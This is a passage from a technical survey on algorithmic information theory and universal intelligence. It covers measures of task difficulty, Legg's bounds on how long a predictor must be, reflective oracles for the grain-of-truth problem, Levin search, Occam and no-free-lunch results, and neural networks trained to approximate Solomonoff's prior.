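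Chess shows why running time matters. Its rules fit into a short program, and so does the instruction to search every line of play to the end. But if each position allows 30 moves and a game lasts 80 half-moves, there are 30⁸⁰ lines, and searching them all adds about 393 bits to the total. A longer program can lower the total if each added bit more than halves the running time.

Endless games can be hard even when the measure of difficulty ignores computation time. A short program can define the game in which an agent loses as soon as its moves prove compressible, but no computable deterministic agent survives it forever. Hernández-Orallo's bound doesn't apply, because no finite number of rounds settles the result.

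### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, scores an agent relative to a goal. The score is the negative logarithm of the chance that a policy drawn from the universal prior does at least as well as the agent. If that chance is 1 in 1,024, the agent scores 10 bits.

For a game that a deterministic agent either wins or loses, this score is closely related to W(q). If the agent loses, every policy does at least as well, so its score is 0. If it wins, only policies that are also certain to win can match it. Their combined weight is at most W(q) and at least the weight of the simplest winner. Every certain winner therefore gets the same score, which is close to −log W(q) unless the environment is exotic. In the labyrinth, a hero with a 9-bit program and one who replays a list of 10,000 bits both score about 9 bits. An environment's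 difficulty is thus about equal to the intelligence an agent shows by beating it.

An agent's score can exceed its own complexity by at most a constant, because the agent itself is one of the policies that do at least as well as it does. For example, a 100-bit agent can't score much above 100 bits, however demanding the goal.

Kosoy's measure is also less sensitive to the reference machine than the Legg–Hutter score, at least when the environment and goal are fixed. Suppose switching machines changes the length of any agent's shortest program by at most c bits. Then the combined weight of any set of agents changes by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, so −log W(q) changes by at most c. But if the environment is unknown, calculating how well a policy does requires a prior over environments, and the choice of machine can again change the ranking.

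### What stands in the way of computing them

| Measure | What it scores | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | An agent in all environments | It needs K(q) for infinitely many environments |
| Length of the shortest acceptable agent | An environment | A shorter program may still be running |
| The same, plus the logarithm of running time | An environment | The search is finite but far too long in practice |
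| −log W(q) | An environment | A program can approximate W(q) only from below |
| Kosoy's measure | An agent with one goal | It needs the total weight of all policies that do at least as well |

Counting running time makes difficulty computable in principle for finite tasks. Once a search has found an acceptable agent whose length plus the logarithm of its steps is 50 bits, it can stop any other program when that sum exceeds 50. The only exception is a random task in which an agent's expected result is so close to the threshold that no approximation can determine whether the agent is acceptable.

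The earliest practical test in this tradition, Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, used Levin complexity for this reason. It asks people to continue letter sequences of known complexity. For example, a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so it continues with g. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, which also makes the answer less dependent on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that the results for humans were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test covers only prediction, since the answers don't affect what comes next.

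For their own score, they proposed generating environments as random programs and testing the agent in each. If coin tosses produce the programs, short ones turn up more often, so the rewards can be averaged without further weighting. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype of this test and ran it on several learning agents. Leike and Hutter credit Legg and Veness with the idea of a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2.

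Hernández-Orallo's 2013 paper tests his measures of difficulty on a much smaller class of environments, in which agents are placed in a row of cells that change according to fixed rules. He writes the agents in a very simple language, estimates their complexity by compressing their programs, and compares this complexity with the agents' rewards. An earlier test had estimated an environment's difficulty from the complexity of its rules, an approach he found unsatisfactory.

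## Why an agent that succeeds everywhere must be complex

The difficulty of an environment measures how long an agent must be to succeed in that environment alone, but a general-purpose agent has to succeed in many. In 2006, Legg asked how long a predictor must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. His predictors are programs that always return a guess at the next bit, with no limits on data, time or memory. As before, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point.

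### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For every computable predictor p, there is a sequence on which p guesses every bit wrong. We build this sequence by making each bit the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if p guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

A program for the sequence consists of p and a short loop that runs p and flips its answer. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the loop and is the same for every p.

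Randomizing its guesses does not help the predictor p much. The loop can estimate how likely p is to guess a 1 and print the bit that p is less likely to guess, so at every step p is right with a probability of at most about one half.

### About n bits for all sequences up to n bits

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, and even one that learns all the fairly simple sequences can't be short. Legg proves this with a brief argument. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p must then have complexity greater than n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the loop, so K(p) must be more than n − c. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of at least 10,000 bits itself, minus the length of the loop.

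A predictor of only slightly more than n bits is enough. Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs print a few bits and then stop printing, and there is no general way to tell whether more bits will come. The predictor therefore stores one number, h, the number of these programs that print forever. After seeing k bits, it runs the programs until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, which must eventually happen because h programs never stop printing. It then takes the first program, in a fixed order, whose first k bits match the data, and guesses that program's next bit.

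At first, the predictor may follow a program that will later stop printing, or one whose output matches the true sequence so far but will later differ from it. There are finitely many programs, so eventually all those that will stop printing have stopped, and any two that print different sequences have already differed, after which every guess is right.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so storing h in self-delimiting form takes about n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits, plus the fixed length of the rest of the predictor.

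### Single sequences that need long predictors

The prediction complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest computable predictor that learns it. It exceeds the complexity of the sequence by at most a constant, because a predictor can contain a program for the sequence and read its guesses from the output. It can be far smaller than the complexity of the sequence, as with a million coin tosses followed by zeros.

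A complex sequence can be easy to predict even if it never becomes simple, as that one does once the tosses are over. Suppose a sequence repeats the same block of a million coin tosses forever. However much of the beginning we remove, the rest still has a complexity of about a million bits. Yet *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), describes a short predictor that learns every sequence that eventually repeats a block forever. It tries different pairs of lengths for the opening and the block until a pair fits the data, then predicts that the block will keep repeating.

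Legg proves that for every n, there is a single sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. So a predictor may have to be long to learn even one sequence, not just to cover many.

Suppose we want the construction to defeat only three predictors: "always 0", "always 1", and one that starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit. At each step, we find the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far, choosing the earliest listed if there is a tie, and print the opposite of its guess. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first two predictors are wrong half the time, and the third is always wrong.

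This works for any finite list. With three predictors, for example, the one with the fewest mistakes so far makes another at every step. For any number E, all three will therefore have made more than E mistakes after at most 3(E + 1) steps, so every predictor on the list keeps making mistakes forever.

Legg applies this to the list of all valid predictors shorter than n bits, which are the programs that return a guess for every possible input. No algorithm can recognise these programs, but knowing how many there are is again enough. After k bits, the construction tests all programs shorter than n bits on every input of up to k bits, until that many have answered every time. Once k is large enough, only the valid predictors pass. The count is below 2ⁿ, so the program for the sequence has at most about n + 2 log n bits, plus a constant.

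Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about n + 2 log n mistakes on this sequence, up to a constant, whereas every computable predictor shorter than n bits makes infinitely many. Legg's bound doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor because no program computes it.

*How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) uses the similar name "predictive complexity" for the total loss of a universal predictor that can compute forever. If the loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that bit, the total is −log M(x). At most one string in 2ᵐ then has a loss more than m bits below its length, so almost all records of coin tosses are hard to predict. The two measures can rank sequences in opposite ways. A million coin tosses followed by zeros has a loss of about a million bits but a prediction complexity close to zero, while Legg's hard sequence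 with n = 1,000 has a loss of at most about 1,000 bits but a prediction complexity of at least 1,000.

### Fast sequences are easy

The hard sequences all take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves this by constructing one short predictor that learns every sequence that can be computed quickly, however complex. After seeing n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit with the first program that matches the data. Suppose some program for a sequence prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. The search includes that program once n reaches its length. Any earlier program that prints a different sequence eventually fails to match the data, so the predictor learns the sequence.

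At the 300th bit, this limit already allows 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same proof works with a faster-growing limit, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, as long as a short program can compute it. Any program that computes a sequence of high prediction complexity therefore exceeds every such limit infinitely often.

### Powerful predictors without proofs

No one can identify the most powerful predictors mathematically, even though they exist. Let F be a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For a given n, a program can search the proofs in F in order. If it finds a proof of this statement for some predictor p, it prints p and stops.

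This search program contains the axioms of F, a proof checker and the number n, so its length grows only like log n. If it printed a predictor p that really learned all these sequences, the complexity of p would be at most the length of the search program, up to a constant. But the complexity of p must also be about n bits. These two bounds contradict each other for large n, so F does not prove the statement for any predictor.

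If the axioms and the proof checker take 1,000 bits, the limit on n is about 1,020, plus or minus a constant. Legg likewise estimates a limit of around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems and reference machines, though he doesn't show a calculation.

Legg states the theorem for every consistent F, but his proof also assumes the stronger condition that what F proves is true. We can close this gap if F is strong enough to prove his lower bound. F would then prove that p has complexity greater than n − c bits. F would also prove, from the steps of the search, that p has a much shorter program, so F would be inconsistent.

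Despite the theorem, someone could write such a predictor by taking Legg's construction for n = 10,000 and filling in the correct value of h, which is one of fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ possible numbers. If the number is too large, the program will at some point wait forever, and if it is too small, the program may miss sequences that take a long time to compute. But F can't prove for any number that the resulting program is good enough. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

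### From predictors to agents

Legg extends both results to agents that learn from rewards. He argues that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, explicitly or not, to earn rewards. A very powerful computable agent must therefore be complex, and beyond some point no proof can identify one.

He gives this argument in words, but we can make it exact for any class of environments that includes prediction tasks. An environment that reveals a sequence bit by bit and rewards every correct guess is only a constant number of bits longer than the program for the sequence. An agent that eventually earns the full reward in every round, in every such environment of up to n bits, is a predictor that learns all sequences of up to about n bits. It therefore needs about n bits itself.

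The conclusion can fail for other classes of environments. For example, if every environment in a class gives the full reward whatever the agent does, the simplest program succeeds in all of them.

### One agent for each environment, or one for all

Legg's lower bound is compatible with Epstein's theorem, which gives a short deterministic winner for any single environment that is not exotic and that random play can beat with reasonable probability. Epstein's theorem lets us choose the agent after we know the environment, whereas Legg's bound concerns one agent, chosen first, that must win in every environment. The difference is the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is".

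A simple family of games shows how much the order matters. For each deterministic agent p with two possible actions, 0 and 1, let E(p) be the environment that always replies 0 and halts, with a win for the player, as soon as the player's action differs from the one p would take. In every such environment, one of two trivial agents wins. "Always 0" wins unless p always plays 0, in which case "always 1" wins.

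Suppose one deterministic agent beats E(p) for every program p of up to n bits. Its own program must be longer than n bits. Otherwise, it would have to play in the environment built from its own program, where it fails because it never departs from that program's moves. A program of about n + 2 log n bits is enough, because it can store and play a list of n + 1 moves that differs from the opening moves of every agent of up to n bits. Such a list exists because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ of these agents.

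An agent that tosses coins beats every environment E(p) with probability one, and its program is very short. Randomness therefore replaces n bits of program in this family, but not in prediction, where an agent that guesses at random never stops making mistakes.

Some single sequences need long predictors because of what counts as success, not because of the order of the quantifiers. Legg's predictors have to be right at every step from some point on, whereas Epstein's agents have to win in finite time.

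### Do hard sequences contain halting information?

Legg builds his hard sequences from the number of valid predictors below a given length. This number resembles the number of halting programs, so the sequences might be exotic, in which case the term for halting information in Epstein's bound could account for their difficulty. Legg does not make this comparison, but we can test whether the sequences are exotic by asking how much the halting sequence H would help to describe one.

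Suppose r bits are enough to describe a program for the sequence when H is available. We can turn this description into a computable predictor of about r bits:

1. The predictor approximates H by running all programs for longer and longer and marking those that have halted.
2. It applies the r-bit description to each approximation, which gives it a candidate program for the sequence.
3. It runs the candidate until the candidate has printed the next bit, but switches to a new candidate whenever a better approximation of H produces one.

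The description uses only finitely many bits of H, and the approximation eventually gets all of them right. After that, the candidate is a correct program for the sequence, so the predictor makes no more mistakes. The predictor never waits forever, since it abandons every wrong candidate that doesn't print.

No predictor shorter than n bits learns the hard sequence, so r must be at least n, up to a constant. Even without H, the sequence has a program of about n + 2 log n bits, so H shortens the program by at most a small multiple of log n bits.

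The comparison holds one level higher. A program halts if it eventually stops, and it is a valid predictor if, for every input, it eventually returns a guess. With H, we can check whether a program answers any particular input, but not whether it answers all of them. Checking all inputs requires the halting sequence of machines that can consult H, and this second sequence determines the number of valid predictors of each length.

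Because hard sequences have little halting information, Epstein's theorem applies to finite games that use them. Suppose an environment reveals a hard sequence with n = 1,000,000 and halts once the agent has guessed 20 bits in a row correctly. An agent that guesses by tossing coins eventually wins with probability one, so by the theorem some deterministic agent also wins and has complexity at most a constant multiple of log n, where log n is about 20. An agent that guesses every bit correctly from some point on must have a complexity of about a million bits.

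### Is n bits a small price?

Legg's bound hardly limits the length of practical programs. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so the bound allows a program of this size to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to nearly 8 million bits. A single short predictor learns all the sequences that can be computed quickly, so a longer program is needed only for sequences that nobody could compute in practice.

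But making a program longer improves its predictions only if the added code contains the information it needs, which for Legg's predictor is the digits of h.

The short predictor for fast sequences is also extremely slow. After 100 bits, it runs up to 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each. If we limit the predictor's time, the lower bound applies to fast sequences too. Flipping a guess takes almost no time, so computing the sequence that defeats a predictor takes about as long as computing the predictor's guesses. A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can compute within some time limit must therefore have about n bits itself or take longer than that limit.

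We don't know whether n bits would be enough under a time limit. Legg's construction with n + 2 log n bits relies on unlimited time, and he gives no fast version. He suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and also asking how quickly a predictor learns, but expects this to be a much harder problem. So for practical values of n, a predictor can be short, but it may take a long time to run.

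### Opponents as capable as the agent

In Legg's proof, the environment defeats a predictor by containing a copy of it. An agent can also fail to predict an environment that wasn't designed to defeat it, if that environment contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI's mixture contains every lower-computable environment, but AIXI is not lower-computable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore generally outside the mixture, so dominance does not guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict it.

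Game theorists had met this difficulty earlier. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a prior over their opponents' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule and always choose the best reply. A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior does, the players in an infinitely repeated game approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors are over that class.

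It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the game repeats forever and every strategy in the class cooperates until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy that never defects first. A player who expects an opponent from this class will cooperate until a defection seems likely enough to come soon, and then defect. This reply is itself in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the class loses this property if it also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move.

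Adding the missing reply to the class does not solve the problem. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, the enlarged class changes what the other player expects and therefore that player's best reply. This new reply may also be missing, and adding it changes the first player's expectations in turn. A solution needs a class that already contains the best replies to itself.

### Reflective oracles

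Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein obtain such a class by giving all agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machine T may consult the same oracle. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer no. In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random.

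Legg's argument fails if the oracle is free to answer at random. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in this borderline case, so there is no contradiction.

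An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with a probability of one half plus half the difference between the actions' values, which range from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is then optimal. The best replies therefore belong to the same class of machines as the opponents. This class contains all computable strategies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a Bayesian agent over the corresponding environments has a grain of truth even against other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

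Some reflective oracles are limit computable. Leike and colleagues describe a search that finds one in stages. At stage k, a program considers possible answers to the first k questions, with their probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps each and discards any set of answers that the results contradict or that doesn't refine a set from the stage before. There are finitely many sets at each stage, and at least one line of refinements survives forever because a reflective oracle exists. The program's answers eventually settle on such a line.

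A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem, since it may give either answer about a machine that never outputs anything. If a machine could decide halting with every reflective oracle, it could also compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite without any randomness, which is a contradiction.

### Convergence between equals

A grain of truth lets an agent predict its opponents, but a Bayesian player who doesn't know the rules of the game may still explore too little. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. They prove that if all players use it, play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game.

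Kalai and Lehrer's original problem concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in the preprint *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to this problem. They supply one and show that such players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

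The result covers games in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomise, such as matching pennies. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracles from yes-or-no outputs to larger sets of actions and observations, and construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. All their strategies are limit computable.

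In these constructions, an agent's beliefs about the world are still separate from its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a preprint from November 2025, removes this separation. An agent uses a prior over whole universes to predict its own actions as well as its observations. If the agent has a complexity of 1,000 bits and meets one other agent, describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits for both, while two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000. The prior therefore favours universes in which the other agent is similar.

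This can change how the agent plays. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, the usual theory recommends defection because neither player's choice causes the other's. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself, so it prefers to cooperate. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such evidence should guide a decision. The preprint takes the view that it should, partly because this fits current AI models, which also predict actions and observations together.

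The preprint shows that reflective oracles can solve the grain-of-truth problem for these agents too. It also proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is an oracle that answers questions about a universal mixture over machines that can consult the same oracle. When a machine has some probability of producing no output, a reflective oracle may assign that probability to either output, but the inductor leaves it unassigned, as Solomonoff's M does. However, all agents that use the inductor must share one prior, and they can consult it only a bounded number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

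None of these agents is a counterexample to Legg's theorem, because none is computable. We could stop the search for a reflective oracle at some stage and give an agent the answers found so far. That agent would be computable, but a program only slightly longer than the agent could predict its actions and do the opposite.

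## What it costs to find a short winning agent

A proof that a short winner exists does not produce the winner. Epstein notes that his main results ignore the time needed to construct the players, and they also ignore the games someone might lose while looking for the right one. His time-bounded theorem for repeated games limits how long a short program takes to print the winner, but not how long it takes to find that program.

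### As many trials as luck needs

Derandomization shortens the description of a winning agent but doesn't speed up the search for one. In the labyrinth with 512 rooms, a hero who picks corridors at random wins one game in 512, so some program of about 9 bits always wins, up to the slack. Testing every 9-bit program against the minotaur takes at most 2⁹ = 512 games, and the random hero also needs 512 games on average for his first win. The same holds for any chance of winning w, because there are 1/w strings of −log w bits and random play wins once in 1/w games on average.

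The logarithmic slack in the theorem can make the search through programs slower. If it adds 3 log 9 bits, or about 9.5, there are 729 times as many programs to test. Some of them also run forever without outputting a move, and we can't tell these from the slow ones.

The short program does save storage, since a list of the moves from a lucky game would be far longer.

Testing short programs first is much faster than random play when the game has a simple solution. Suppose an agent presses 0 or 1 a thousand times and wins only if it always presses 1. Coin tosses win with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but "always 1" is among the first programs on any sensible list of programs to test. In general, if we draw programs by tossing coins, we need about 1/W(q) games to find a winner, where W(q) is the prior chance of winning. This is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ games random play needs in the button game, but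 about as many as it needs in the labyrinth if the minotaur chooses his numbering by tossing coins.

### When the game cannot be restarted

A hero who gets only one game can't test anything. If one of 512 candidate programs works and he picks one at random, he wins with probability 1/512, the same as if he picked corridors at random.

He can avoid this if he has the programs for the labyrinth and the minotaur, because he can then simulate the trials before he plays. The simulations take only computing time, but he needs a complete description of his opponent to run them.

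Some games allow a search without a restart. If the hero only has to pass through the goal room at some point, he can follow one list of choices after another from wherever he is. A restart helps less if the minotaur draws a new numbering for each game. A list of moves that won one game then has only about a 1/512 chance of winning the next, and we have to test each candidate in many games to estimate how often it wins.

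### Levin search

A search through programs also needs a rule for how long to run each one. In 1973, Levin described a search that works in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of length l, up to k bits, for 2^(k−l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's running time. Because programs are self-delimiting, phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time needed to check the solution. It finishes in the first phase in which its share reaches t, and by the end of that phase the whole search has taken fewer than

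4 · 2ˡ · t

steps. For a 20-bit program that needs a million steps, this is about 4.2 trillion, or 70 minutes at a billion steps per second. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, it is 139 years. The search time is therefore about 2 to the power of the program's Levin complexity, which is its length plus the logarithm of its running time.

For any fixed program, 2ˡ is a constant, so Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than the best program for a type of problem. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10³⁰.

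Levin search may take longer than random play in the labyrinth. A hero who picks at random needs about 512 games of 5,000 turns each, or 2.6 million moves. The 9-bit hero's length multiplies the search time by only about 2,000, but his running time has no useful upper bound. If the minotaur runs short programs to defeat the lists they print, only very slow short programs can beat him.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that compressing a solution by Δ more bits speeds up its discovery by a factor of 2^Δ. If earlier data shortens the 40-bit program to 20 bits, the search takes 70 minutes instead of 139 years. With the universal prior as the compressor, the logarithm of the speed-up is the information that the past data and the solution share. Data from other labyrinths can therefore help only if those labyrinths have something in common with this one.

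### Drawing one agent at the start

Instead of searching, an agent can also toss coins before the first round to generate a program for an agent, then follow that program for the rest of the game. The coins produce any given computable agent p with probability about 2^−K(p). If winnings can never be negative, the expected winnings of this strategy are therefore at least about 2^−K(p) times those of p. This holds in any environment, including random or uncomputable ones.

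The fraction doesn't depend on how long the game lasts, but it is tiny, about one in a million for a 20-bit agent and one in 10³⁰ for a 100-bit agent. In a game that an agent either wins or loses, this strategy's expected winnings are W(q), up to a constant factor. In the labyrinth, the strategy does about as well as picking corridors at random.

A strategy can also have a high expected value and still almost certainly fail. Suppose a player starts with one dollar and can bet any part of his money on each bit of a sequence, at even odds. A 20-bit agent that knows the sequence bets everything each time and has 2¹⁰⁰ dollars after 100 rounds. The player who draws one program expects at least 2⁸⁰ dollars, but only because he has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing that agent.

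In this game he can do better by dividing his dollar among all the programs according to their prior weights and letting each program bet its share. The 20-bit agent's share is then certain to grow to 2⁸⁰ dollars. Solomonoff's predictor works the same way, with probability in place of money. A hero in a labyrinth can't divide himself, so he has to choose one program.

The guarantee fails if winnings can be negative. Suppose the player names 1 or −1 in the first round, the environment then names 1 or −1 too, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. For any strategy, including a random one, some environment names the number the player was less likely to choose. The player's expected winnings are then zero or negative, although a trivial agent that names the same number as the environment gains a point in every later round.

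If no choice affects later rounds, a player can learn while playing. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and after each round the player sees the payoff each choice would have given. A standard method gives each strategy a weight, reduces it when the strategy does badly, and draws each choice according to the current weights. With suitable settings and prior weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the player's expected total over a million rounds is at most about 2,600 points below that of any given 20-bit strategy, whereas the single draw guarantees only a millionth of that strategy's total.

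### How many examples a short hypothesis needs

Short programs are cheaper to test on data than they are to find. Suppose we choose among at most 2ᵇ hypotheses that answer yes or no, and test them on examples drawn independently from the same source. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time answers n examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any such hypothesis survives is therefore below 2ᵇ · e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

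n ≥ (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. This is the Occam bound for finite classes.

For 100-bit hypotheses, an error of 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, we need (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,478 examples. Each additional bit requires only about 14 more examples, but it doubles the number of hypotheses. At a billion hypotheses per second, checking all 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 40 trillion years.

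The same calculation applies to agents if every game is drawn independently from one source. Suppose one of 2¹⁰⁰ candidate heroes finds the ladder in 1,478 labyrinths in a row, each drawn independently from that source. We can then be 99 per cent confident that he will succeed in at least 95 per cent of future labyrinths drawn from it. Repeated wins in the same labyrinth would not justify this confidence, because the games would not be independent.

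### A short program for any table of answers

Learning theory often represents data as a partial table, with yes or no entered for some numbers and the rest left blank. Epstein proved in 2019 that such a table can be completed by a program whose length is at most the number of filled entries plus the table's halting information, up to a logarithmic term.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers with 40-bit numbers and one yes-or-no answer from each. A plain list of the numbers and answers takes 41,000 bits. By the theorem, unless the table is exotic, a program of about 1,000 bits returns the right answer for all 1,000 customers. It doesn't need to record which numbers belong to customers because it returns an answer for every 40-bit number.

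The proof represents a complete table as a sequence of bits. In Epstein's example, entries 2 and 4 are both 0, so the sequence can begin with 0000, 0010, 1000 or 1010. Coin tosses produce one of these beginnings with probability 1/4, and with n filled entries the probability is 2⁻ⁿ. By dominance, the universal prior gives this set of beginnings at least about the same probability, so by the set theorem a program of about n bits prints one of them. The completed table has 0 in every entry after the printed bits.

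A program of this length is not evidence of learning, because one exists for almost any set of answers. If the 1,000 customers had answered by tossing coins, some program of about 1,000 bits would still match them all, but we would expect it to get only half of the next customers right. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, the Occam bound allows an error of more than 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, a hypothesis that fits 1,000 examples can have at most about 65 bits.

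A 9-bit program that wins a game with one-in-512 odds is not impressive, because we would expect to find one by luck after testing about 512 programs.

### No free lunch

The Occam bound assumes that some short hypothesis fits the data. The "no free lunch" theorem describes what happens without that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. If there are two labels and every possible labelling is equally likely, the expected share of wrong guesses is one half for any algorithm, because exactly half of the labellings that fit the data give an unseen item one label and half give it the other.

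Lattimore and Hutter object to the uniform average because someone who used it to predict the colour of the sky after a thousand years of blue would consider green as likely as blue for tomorrow. Almost all labellings are also incompressible, so a uniform average is mostly over problems with no pattern to learn.

They replace it with the normalised universal prior and prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half. In their setting, the items are all strings of n bits, a fixed number k of them are unseen, and n is large. The only pattern the proof uses is the labelling that marks every string yes. This labelling keeps at least a fixed probability however large n becomes, while any labelling that marks all the seen strings yes but some unseen string no becomes very improbable. If all the seen labels are yes, the algorithm therefore guesses yes. Otherwise it guesses always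 yes or always no, whichever has the lower expected error, which is at most one half.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the error may be only slightly below one half. Their stronger result is about an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling of all n items that fits the training data. If a small fraction θ of the items has labels and the list of items is itself simple, the share of errors on the rest is at most about

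2K / (nθ)

where K is the complexity of the correct labelling given the items, measured by −log M. For a million items, 10,000 labels and a K of 100 bits, this is 2 per cent. The full bound adds two constants to the numerator, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 each, so a more realistic figure is between 4 and 12 per cent.

The training items must be selected at random. Suppose the items are the 16 strings of four bits and the correct label is the first bit. If the algorithm is trained on only the first eight strings in numerical order, every label is 0, so it picks the simplest rule, "always 0", and gets the remaining eight wrong. If coin tosses select the training items, it will very likely find the right rule, though for strings this short that also depends on the reference machine.

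Neither result removes the need for an assumption about the world. The universal prior favours problems with short descriptions, and no theorem guarantees that the problems we face have them. The algorithm is also uncomputable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey of the approach, concludes that no learning method is universal in this sense. It traces the difficulty to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam used the argument about flipping a predictor's guesses to show that no computable method can learn every computable sequence.

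### Approximating the prior

The first approximations replaced the set of all programs with a smaller one. MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness, Hutter and others published in 2011, uses a mixture of prediction trees that use only the recent history. It estimates the value of each action from randomly sampled futures instead of evaluating every possible future.

A later approach trains a neural network to imitate the universal prior. In the peer-reviewed paper *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length, running time and output length, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the outputs. A perfectly trained network with enough capacity would make the same predictions as a time-limited universal prior, and these would approach Solomonoff's as the limits and the amount of data grew. Most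 random programs produce dull output, so the researchers changed the distribution over programs, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal if the new distribution is computable, gives every finite beginning of a program a positive probability and gives each infinite program probability zero.

To check the method, they also trained networks on sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An existing algorithm called context tree weighting computes the optimal predictions for these sequences. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM, an older type of network with a running memory, matched the optimal predictor. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still worked but the Transformers had difficulty. Large Transformers trained on the universal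 machine's output also did well on other tasks. Finding the exact optimum for that output would take far too much computation, so it is hard to say how close the networks came.

In the peer-reviewed article *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) develop the approach further and emphasise that the theory does not yet cover imperfect training. Li and Teng (2026) take up imperfect training in an October preprint, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They report no experiments, and they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked and revised them.

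Li and Teng measure imperfection by η, the number of bits by which a predictor's expected training loss over a whole sequence exceeds the minimum. Averaged over environments according to the training prior, the imperfection adds at most η · ln 2 to the total squared error. But in a single environment with prior weight w, the total squared error can be as large as about

1.1 · (log(1/w) + η/w)

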